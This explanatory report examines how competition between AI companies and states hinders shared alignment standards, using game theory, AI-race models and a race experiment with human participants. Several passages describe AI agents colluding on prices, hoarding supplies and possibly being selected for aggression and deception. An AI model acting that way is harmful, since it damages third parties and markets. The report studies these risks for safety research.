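# Competition between companies and states as an obstacle to cooperative multi-agent AI alignment

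## What cooperative multi-agent alignment asks of rivals

Cooperative multi-agent alignment means making AI systems that serve different parties act compatibly with one another and with everyone they affect. It extends AI alignment, which concerns a single system and its principal (the person, company or state it acts for). Companies now sell AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking, buying and negotiating with little supervision. As more principals use agents, more agents deal with agents that serve somebody else. Making those dealings go well requires shared rules among developers and principals, many of whom compete with one another. The governments that could make such rules law are often rivals too.

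### One system, one principal

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "alignment" for the task of getting one AI system to act on its principal's values and preferences. They call this the thin sense of the word, and it counts an agent that faithfully serves a swindler as aligned. Other writers use a thick sense, in which an aligned system also has to do good.

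Even the thin version is hard to achieve. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify when the agent must ask before acting, whether it may delegate work to other agents, or which ways of making money the user would reject. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that nobody can judge a system aligned without saying for whom. A system can perform almost perfectly, in full view of its overseers, and still serve one group at another's expense.

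Suppose, though, that engineers had solved all of this. Two rival bakery chains buy flour from the same mills, and each uses an AI agent to do its purchasing. Both agents are honest with their owners, keep to their budgets and pursue only their own firm's interest. After a poor harvest, each agent calculates that the other chain may buy up the remaining stock, so each orders three months' supply instead of the usual one. The price jumps. Both chains pay more for flour that sits in a warehouse, while small bakeries that buy week by week can't get any. Neither agent has malfunctioned or disobeyed, yet both chains and the small bakeries would have been better off if the chains had ordered as usual.

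Hammond and colleagues describe a lower-stakes version in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is convenient for its user, but a few thousand would leave the restaurants with every table booked and half of them empty.

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case. After an earthquake, agents for a charity, two national governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid together. They share that goal, but the charity wants aid to go where need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The paper is a position paper that reports no experiment. It argues that developers should treat three things as one problem: whether the agents complete the shared task, whether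 each respects its user's preferences, and whether the result respects wider human values. Agents can succeed at some of these and fail at the rest. For instance, the two governments' agents might quickly agree on a division of supplies that leaves out the worst-hit town. This is why the definition of cooperative multi-agent alignment includes the words "everyone they affect".

### How well-behaved agents fail together

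Hammond and colleagues sort failures between agents by how far the agents' goals overlap and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. To demonstrate this, the team trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on different driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as drivers do in the United States, and the other to the left, following an Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without the special training failed in two. The experiment is small, the models are now several generations old, and the team expects this type of failure to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating. Still, each model had learned a sound rule, so the experiment isolates the effect of combining incompatible rules.

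Conflict is used here in a broader sense than usual, to mean any outcome among agents with partly overlapping goals that they could have made better for at least one of them without making another worse off. It includes wars and lawsuits, but also the flour-buying, even though neither chain bore the other any ill will. It also includes a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers its standards because others have lowered theirs or are expected to.

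Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically. A 2020 study by Assad and colleagues, recounted by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with more than one. The margins don't show how this happened, but the programs had probably learned to stop undercutting each other. The bakery agents could similarly settle into low bids and leave each other's mills alone. Their behaviour would be entirely compatible, but the mills would earn less.

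Better AI should make miscoordination rarer. But Hammond and colleagues say it may make conflict and collusion worse, because these arise from the agents' goals, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

The same report lists seven risk factors that make these failures more likely, including private information, runaway feedback and weak security. Competition between principals most directly affects two others, selection pressures and commitment problems.

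A selection pressure is any force that determines which traits persist in a population of AI systems. Training is one, and so are the later choices of developers, customers and regulators about which systems to keep, copy or drop. Hammond and colleagues warn against equating selection pressure with competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing adapts. But people often select systems by how well they compete. If each bakery chain reviewed its purchasing agent every quarter and kept whichever version secured more flour than the rival did, agents that hoard would outlast agents that hold back, even though no manager asked for hoarding. Hammond and colleagues consider it plausible that selecting on relative performance, where one agent's loss is another's gain, favours aggression and deception, but they list this as an open question. Experiments with competing AI agents bear directly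 on it.

Commitment problems arise when a party would gain from making a promise but cannot get anyone to believe it. Each bakery chain could promise to order only a month's flour. But neither can see into the other's warehouse, and a chain that keeps its promise while the other breaks it will run out of bread. High stakes make the problem worse by raising the reward for breaking the promise. Hammond and colleagues cite the hypothesis that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because a rising Russia could not credibly promise not to expand.

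AI could ease the problem. Engineers can build an agent that erases confidential information after a negotiation, which no human negotiator can reliably promise to do. In theory, agents could also read each other's code before deciding whether to trust each other, though nobody has yet put this to practical use. But the ability to make reliable promises would also strengthen threats. Ransomware, for example, becomes more effective if the attacker can guarantee that the files will be restored after payment.

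### Where a shared standard can sit

Rivals who want to avoid these failures need a shared alignment standard, which is a rule that several competing parties accept for how AI systems should behave or how developers should train, test or release them. Such a rule can exist at three levels.

Cooperative multi-agent alignment might require rivals to fix the format in which their agents exchange messages, give each agent an identifier that others can check, or make certain actions reversible. It might also require developers to restrict training methods that reward deception, or to test their agents against each other's before release. Hammond and colleagues think that joint testing may be necessary and that commercial secrecy could prevent it. States cooperate through laws and treaties. The people, data and computers behind these systems are spread over many jurisdictions, and coordinated international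 oversight of AI has so far moved slowly.

Even within one level, self-interest supports some rules more than others. Private companies will probably build communication protocols for agents unprompted, because an agent that can deal with other agents earns more money. Hammond and colleagues expect the same companies to tend to build too little of the infrastructure for monitoring agents and reporting incidents. Competition is therefore unlikely to obstruct every shared standard equally. Game theory can describe more exactly where to expect the obstruction.

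### Three games

In each table below, two rivals, A and B, choose whether to adopt or skip a standard without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B adopts | B skips |
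|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two rival firms, A and B, each decide whether to follow a standard of six months of safety testing before release. If B tests, A gets a payoff of 4 by skipping the tests and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. B faces the same choice, so both skip and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had tested. Trust alone doesn't solve this, because a firm that is certain its rival will test still gains by skipping.

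Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need enforcement. With these payoffs, a penalty larger than 1 for skipping makes adoption the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 2. Better verification, meaning checks that each party keeps the agreement, therefore lowers the penalty needed. Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can also punish each other. A firm that skips gains 1 in that round, but loses 2 in every later round in which its rival skips in return. This threat loses its force when a single round may decide everything, as in the race for one prize that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled.

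The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, each party prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other does not.

| Stag hunt | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A skips | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither firm wants to cheat on a rival that tests, so the obstacle is doubt about whether the rival will. If A thinks B will adopt the standard with probability *p*, adopting gives A an average of 4*p*, and skipping gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Adopting is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A firm that sincerely wants the standard will therefore skip it if it thinks its rival is only 50% likely to adopt.

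So in the stag hunt, each side needs assurance that the other will adopt. A conditional commitment, which binds a party only while its rivals meet a stated condition, suits this game well because it protects A from adopting alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a party gains by breaking the same promise, so a penalty is needed to enforce it.

In a coordination game, the parties gain by making the same choice and lose by differing.

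| Coordination game | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A skips | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here the standard might be a new format in which agents identify themselves, and the alternative is to keep the old one. Either format works if everyone uses it, as with driving on the left or the right. If the parties' interests coincide and they can talk, one can announce its choice and the rest can follow, since nobody gains by lying or deviating. Companies may still argue over whose format to adopt, but they have no reason to oppose having a shared one.

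In practice, a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt can look identical to an observer, who may see two rivals skipping the standard and blaming each other in either case. The difference appears only when one side gets good evidence that the other will adopt the standard. That evidence leads it to adopt too in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Cause, stated reason and pretext

This report tests the claim that market competition and national rivalry make shared alignment standards less likely. The mechanism is competitive pressure, which means that a company or state expects to lose customers, money, security or influence if it is slower or more restrained than a rival. Companies and governments often cite this pressure, and they can mean several things when they do.

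Competition is a cause of a party's decision to reject or drop a standard when the party would have adopted or kept it had the rival been absent or far behind. It is a stated reason when the party cites competition to explain its choice. It is a pretext when the party cites competition but would have made the same choice without a rival, perhaps because the standard was expensive or a minister disliked regulation. Readers can't tell a true reason from a pretext by reading a press release, since the wording would be the same. Competition can also be an unstated cause. For example, a company might drop a test because it fears a rival but announce that the test was flawed.

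Competitive pressure consists of *expected* loss, so a government that drops a safety rule because it sincerely but badly overestimates a foreign programme is still responding to competition. Better information about the rival may be the remedy in that case.

Several kinds of evidence help to separate these possibilities. Private documents may differ from public statements. A party's conduct may change when its lead over its nearest rival grows or shrinks. Similar organisations without close rivals may have made the same choice, which would count against competition as the cause. Perhaps the most informative test is how a company responds to a proposed rule that would bind all the competitors equally. If it blamed competition for its choice and then opposes the rule, its explanation becomes less credible. The explanation could still be true, because the company may doubt that anyone could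 verify compliance, or its most dangerous rival may be in a country that the rule doesn't cover.

### What experts expect

Many specialists take the danger seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

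Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity among 24 risks, at 3.49 out of 5. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6%, compared with about 21% for each of the other two. The severity rating for competitive dynamics came from experts who considered themselves knowledgeable about it. When the researchers asked every expert to name three top concerns from all 24 risks, it did not make the top five.

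Saeri and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do. Earlier forecasting research found that subject specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do.

A more basic problem is that the ratings cannot show whether rivalry causes lower standards, because the description given to the experts already defined competitive dynamics as a race between developers or states "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts estimated how much harm would follow, but nobody asked them to establish whether the link holds or how often. Their written comments mention race pressures and first-mover advantages. This is useful testimony about reasons from people close to the field, but it does not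 establish the link. Saeri and colleagues interpret the results as a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the disadvantage alone while society at large benefits. This interpretation follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, which they took from economic theory rather than from the ratings.

The panel lowered its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics to about 7% for a scenario where organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. But that scenario assumes they make these efforts, and the dispute is over whether rivalry allows them to.

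## A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the idea that rivals lower each other's safety standards into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by being less careful. The paper first appeared as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Later work that reaches more hopeful conclusions mostly does so by changing one of the model's assumptions.

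### Rules and payoffs

Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

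A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

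### Two teams that know where they stand

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be just under *s* − Δ, the probability that its AI works. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. The follower therefore undercuts the leader when

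*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The most safety the leader can afford is *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with the same cap, and the same reason for it: at that level, winning is no longer worth the extra risk to the follower.

With the same technology and a fixed lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster falls as *e* falls. At *e* = 1, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk is 80%. At *e* = 0.5, it can sustain 0.4, and the risk is 60%. At *e* = 0.2, it can sustain complete safety, and the risk is zero.

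How the leader gets there is easiest to see at *e* = 1. If the leader starts completely safe, the follower can win by cutting its safety to 0.79. The leader answers with 0.98, the follower with 0.77, and so on. The cuts stop when the follower has no precautions left and the leader is at 0.2. Neither team wanted a dangerous AI, but each cut was a sensible response to the one before.

At *e* = 0.5 both teams would be better off with complete safety, which would give the leader 1 instead of 0.4 and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. The situation therefore resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that each team chooses a level of safety instead of making a yes-or-no choice. At *e* = 1 the follower gets nothing whether the leader wins safely or causes a disaster, so it has no reason to sign an agreement unless the leader offers it a share of the prize. But if the same two teams negotiated before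 either knew who was ahead, both would gain, since each would have an even chance of a safe win.

The formula also gives a reason for one of the earlier tests of whether competition is a cause, which checks whether safety rises and falls with the size of a lead.

### More teams and more information

In a real race nobody chooses the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and average the risk over all the possible draws. A team gains at most one point by dropping every precaution, so a high µ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. They compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's. For µ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

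| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

These are consequences of chosen inputs and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The pattern is what matters.

Adding teams raises the danger because each team then expects to lose less by cutting safety. With no information, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. The expected loss from the cut is ε/*n*, because the added danger hurts the team only if it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). Going from two teams to five leaves the gain unchanged but reduces the expected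 loss from ε/2 to ε/5.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that having no information is always the safest of the three situations in their model. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose a safety level for the average race. Once capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind knows that it must cut its precautions. A leader with a big lead knows that it can take more precautions, but this doesn't make up for the safety lost in close races.

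The rest of the pattern has exceptions. Where enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, two teams face a 78% risk when each knows only its own capability, compared with 67% when everything is public. Adding teams can also reduce the risk slightly when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

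Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and merging them where possible. They are more hesitant about secrecy, which would lower the risk in many cases but could make it harder for teams to reach agreements. In 2013, they thought it was realistic to assume that teams don't know their own capability, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That assumption fits today's developers less well, since each can at least buy and test its rivals' released products.

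### What the model leaves out

In the model, a single winner takes the whole prize. Teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond when a rival cuts corners, or be careful this year in the hope that others will be careful next year. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a dynamic version is possible. They also assume that teams calculate their best choice perfectly, and an experiment with human players has since tested this assumption.

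The score *c* − *s* implies that all safety slows a team down, which is too strong. A reader commented on *AI arms race*, a page of the online forum LessWrong, that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to be of any use. The comment is informal, but the point is sound, because a team can't win the race with a system that ignores its instructions. This narrows the model's scope more than it refutes the model. Teams will take the precautions that help them compete even if no standard requires it, and *s* can be taken to measure the remaining precautions, which do slow them down. How much safety falls into this second group is an empirical question.

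The teams also can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues mention this and suggest that friendlier teams could agree to leave the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* reviews three ways groups solve such problems (government regulation, markets and self-organisation) and concludes that none is likely to be enough by itself. So the 80% risk in the example applies to rivals who have none of these solutions.

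Finally, no outcome in the model is worse than a disaster, but a team with the maximum enmity of 1 considers defeat by its rival equally bad. Treating the two as equal may be harmless when two companies are competing over a product, but it matters a great deal if "disaster" includes the death of everyone on both teams.

### Turning the dilemma into a game where cooperation pays

If the payoffs cause the problem, one remedy is to change them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and ask what would make cooperation more likely. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, so their own employer faced this problem.

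In this model, five conditions make companies more likely to cooperate. High trust means that each company expects the others to cooperate. Shared upside means that everyone gains a lot if all cooperate, and shared downside means that everyone suffers if nobody does. Low exposure means that a company loses little by cooperating alone. Low advantage means that a company gains little by defecting while others cooperate.

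These conditions can change the earlier prisoner's dilemma over safety tests. Its payoffs were 4 for skipping alone, 3 if both firms tested, 1 if both skipped and 0 for testing alone, so a firm did better by skipping even if it trusted its rival to test. Suppose hospitals and banks refuse to buy untested AI, which reduces the payoff for skipping alone to 2.5. This low advantage turns the game into a stag hunt, in which a firm should test if it thinks the chance of its rival testing is above two thirds. If a government also compensates firms that test alone, raising their payoff from 0 to 0.5, the required chance falls to one half. If accidents would also hurt the whole industry, reducing the payoff when both skip from 1 to 0.4, testing is better whatever the rival does.

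In the race model, lowering enmity produces both low exposure and low advantage, because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. The parties may overestimate that gap. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists beliefs worth correcting: that developers can safely ignore risks, that only relative gains matter, and that the parties' interests conflict more than they do. Correcting them could be especially useful between countries that don't share a language or culture. But it works only if the beliefs are mistaken, and two companies bidding for one large contract may be right about how much their interests conflict.

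OpenAI's own summary, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), draws four strategies from the paper: communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, greater transparency, and incentives for meeting standards. The recommendation of transparency is hard to reconcile with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. Whether transparency helps depends partly on what companies reveal. Evidence that a rival runs its safety tests builds trust, whereas evidence that it is two months behind lets the leader work out how much safety work it can do without losing its lead. But a company can't always reveal one without the other, and the same conflict comes up again once the race lasts more than one round.

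### If disaster is worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that disaster is no worse than losing to an enemy. It models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or adopt a moratorium. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all economically relevant work. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

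A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage and corresponds to enmity. Both states get −*C* if there is a disaster, and *C* can be any size. On this scale, the 2016 model sets *C* at 0. States can't fine-tune their safety level. A state that pauses is completely safe, and one that races has a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers.

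Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1), with technological uncertainty at the low level used in the paper's main example. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. If one breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but it also risks a disaster. By the paper's formulas, breaking the pause stops being worthwhile once *C* reaches about 1.6, which means that a disaster is worse than losing by about 1.6 times the difference between winning and losing. A government that took extinction seriously could easily believe a disaster would be that bad.

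But this makes a pause stable only if both states are already pausing. If *C* is below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the "Trust" world, where either a joint pause or a joint race can last. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

In this model, unequal capability makes a joint pause harder. If one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 points that racing adds to a state's score, the state behind will keep to a pause only if *C* is at least 3.6. At *C* = 2, the leader does best to pause even though its rival races, a case Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A longer lead always made the outcome safer in the 2016 model, but here it can leave a careful leader exposed to a rival that races because it is behind.

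When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins later, without any risk. The model therefore treats a moratorium as a delay that solves the safety problem, which a real pause might fail to do. The thresholds also depend on the 15% risk assigned to racing. If that risk were 5%, a state would gain by breaking a joint pause until *C* reached about 2.9.

The paper's final argument is that governments increasingly see the harm from losing control, *C*, as high. It cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes that several governments founded afterwards. These show growing concern, but they are weak evidence that any government considers *C* high enough to stop racing, because signing a declaration or funding an institute barely sets a state back in the race. Roussel and colleagues themselves say that there is currently limited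 room for a moratorium.

### Whether the prize is real

Governments that want to race usually want to be the first to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every cognitive task. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. According to that case, AGI may be achievable soon, and whoever controls it first could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. If an authoritarian rival won, the argument continues, the other side would lose its freedom and security, and that rival is racing or probably will. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

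Supporters of racing also argue that it isn't reckless, because slowing down AI would slow down safety research too. They say safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that such systems may do much of the research themselves.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first brings domination. A state might need to be many steps ahead, say at capability level 30 while its rival is at 15, and such leads are hard to keep. Rivals can imitate a leading model more cheaply than its developer built it, or steal it outright. A state about to fall under another's control would also have strong reasons to sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres. Supporters of racing reply that AI might improve itself so quickly that a small lead would become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a state in this position might lose control of its own AI, and then it wouldn't dominate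 anyone either. They concede that none of these points is conclusive.

They also argue that racing leaves even the likely winner worse off. Aligned AI could still help someone seize power, and the prospect of losing could tempt a nuclear-armed rival into a preventive war. A race also leaves too little time for laws and treaties. They argue that racing harms safety research, the opposite of what the supporters claim. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it, so they learn less at every level of capability. A test that shows a system to be dangerous is also of little use to a developer that would lose the race by stopping.

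A series of payoff tables summarises the argument. In the first, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The dangers of a race lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, which makes a race less attractive but leaves the dilemma intact. Doubts about domination then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff for mutual restraint. Finally, the benefits of cooperation and deterrence raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The result is a stag hunt, in which a state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above one third.

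Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so the exact figure of one third has no significance. Only the change in the value of winning alone breaks the dilemma, so anyone who still believes that the first state to build AGI will dominate the world can accept everything they say about the dangers and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. The increase from 3 to 5 also partly assumes what needs to be proved, since cooperation delivers those benefits only if states can verify and enforce it. Threats of sabotage could also support mutual restraint through deterrence, but they risk military escalation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't commit to this approach.

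They also do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider this case unrealistic because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too. Yet this case worries governments most, and in Roussel and colleagues' example, the harm from a disaster has to be greater here than in any other case for a pause to make sense. Whether a state should pause therefore depends heavily on what its rivals intend. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though many American politicians and executives speak as if a race were under way. If they are right, the United States could provoke China into racing because it fears losing.

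### A race in which rivals can respond

The most thorough challenge to the one-round assumption is *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026). They ask when profit-seeking firms would limit how fast AI capability advances so that safeguards can keep up, without a government forcing them to.

Two firms choose their speed of development continuously, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle, rises at a steady speed *g* below 1. When the more advanced firm is past the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Unlike in the 2016 model, firms can see each other's progress and respond to it at any time, and neither firm ever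 wins outright.

The outcome depends on how the danger from racing compares with the extra growth. Take α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safety threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh condense the disaster risk from racing into one number, the effective hazard. If it is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both also earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing may still be bad for the public, because the firms count a disaster only as lost profits.

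When the hazard is above 0.5, both firms prefer joint pacing, but a firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, which is 1. Between 0.5 and 1, therefore, joint racing and joint pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If its rival will race regardless, the leader loses about 1.5% of its expected profit by slowing down for a while, so it races. If the rival is willing to stop once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a time even against a rival that never does.

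Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing. But even when safety progress is very fast, each firm may still race because it expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues in concluding that transparency helps. If firms' newest systems stay hidden until release, a firm in the example above that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of risk, firms keep pacing only if rivals can react soon enough. Outside evaluators who track a company's unreleased systems could shorten the delay.

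The two results are compatible. In a single round, a team can use knowledge of its rivals only to decide how many precautions to drop. In a continuing contest, teams are discouraged from cheating because their rivals can respond, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But if the first developer of a very powerful AI could shut its rivals out permanently, responding after that would be useless, and the contest would become more like the 2016 model as the development of such an AI approached.

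The new model has its own simplifications. It includes only two firms and assumes that safety advances at the same rate whatever they do, although real companies employ many of the researchers who advance it. It also assumes that the firms agree on how dangerous racing is, whereas real executives disagree. An executive who puts the hazard at 0.3 would see no reason to join a pact that a rival who puts it at 0.8 would find obviously worthwhile.

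## An experiment in which people raced

The race models assume that every team calculates its best choice exactly. Real people may misjudge the odds, copy a rival out of habit or refuse on principle to cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid participants to race each other in pairs to see how people behave.

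### The rules of the race

Each participant played a company competing with another for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Both then saw what the other had chosen and how far each had advanced.

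A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 0.2 probability of ending, so races should last nine rounds on average. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The basic design comes from *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical model of an AI race that Han developed with other colleagues.

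Here is an invented race under the 60% cap that stops after five rounds:

| Round | A chooses | B chooses | A earns | B earns | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 |

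A wins by half a step and has 108.4 units, including the prize. But A played Unsafe in three of the five rounds and so has a 36% chance of losing everything, which makes its expected payoff 69 units. B keeps 6.6 units. If both had played Safe in every round, each would have had 55 units with no risk.

Round 4 decided the race. If A had played Safe in that round, the two would have tied, and each could have expected about 43 units after allowing for the risk. A played Unsafe instead, which raised A's expected earnings to 69 and cut B's to less than 7.

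### A stag hunt with a loophole

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate what a player can expect from making the same choice in every round. Their formulas give these average earnings:

| Cap on risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Under the 10% cap, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. Two Unsafe players also earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so the players have nothing to gain from mutual restraint. Under the higher caps, the players are in a stag hunt because each does best by matching the other's choice.

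However, players can change their choice from round to round. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race under the 90% cap, that choice carries a risk of only 10%, and the player can expect about 99 units instead of 59. So playing Unsafe once can be tempting even where playing it every round would be ruinous.

### What the players did

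The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected less Unsafe play under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but the rates were 56.4% and 55.8% respectively. They also expected Unsafe play to depend on people's general attitude to risk, which they measured by having each participant choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble didn't predict Unsafe play.

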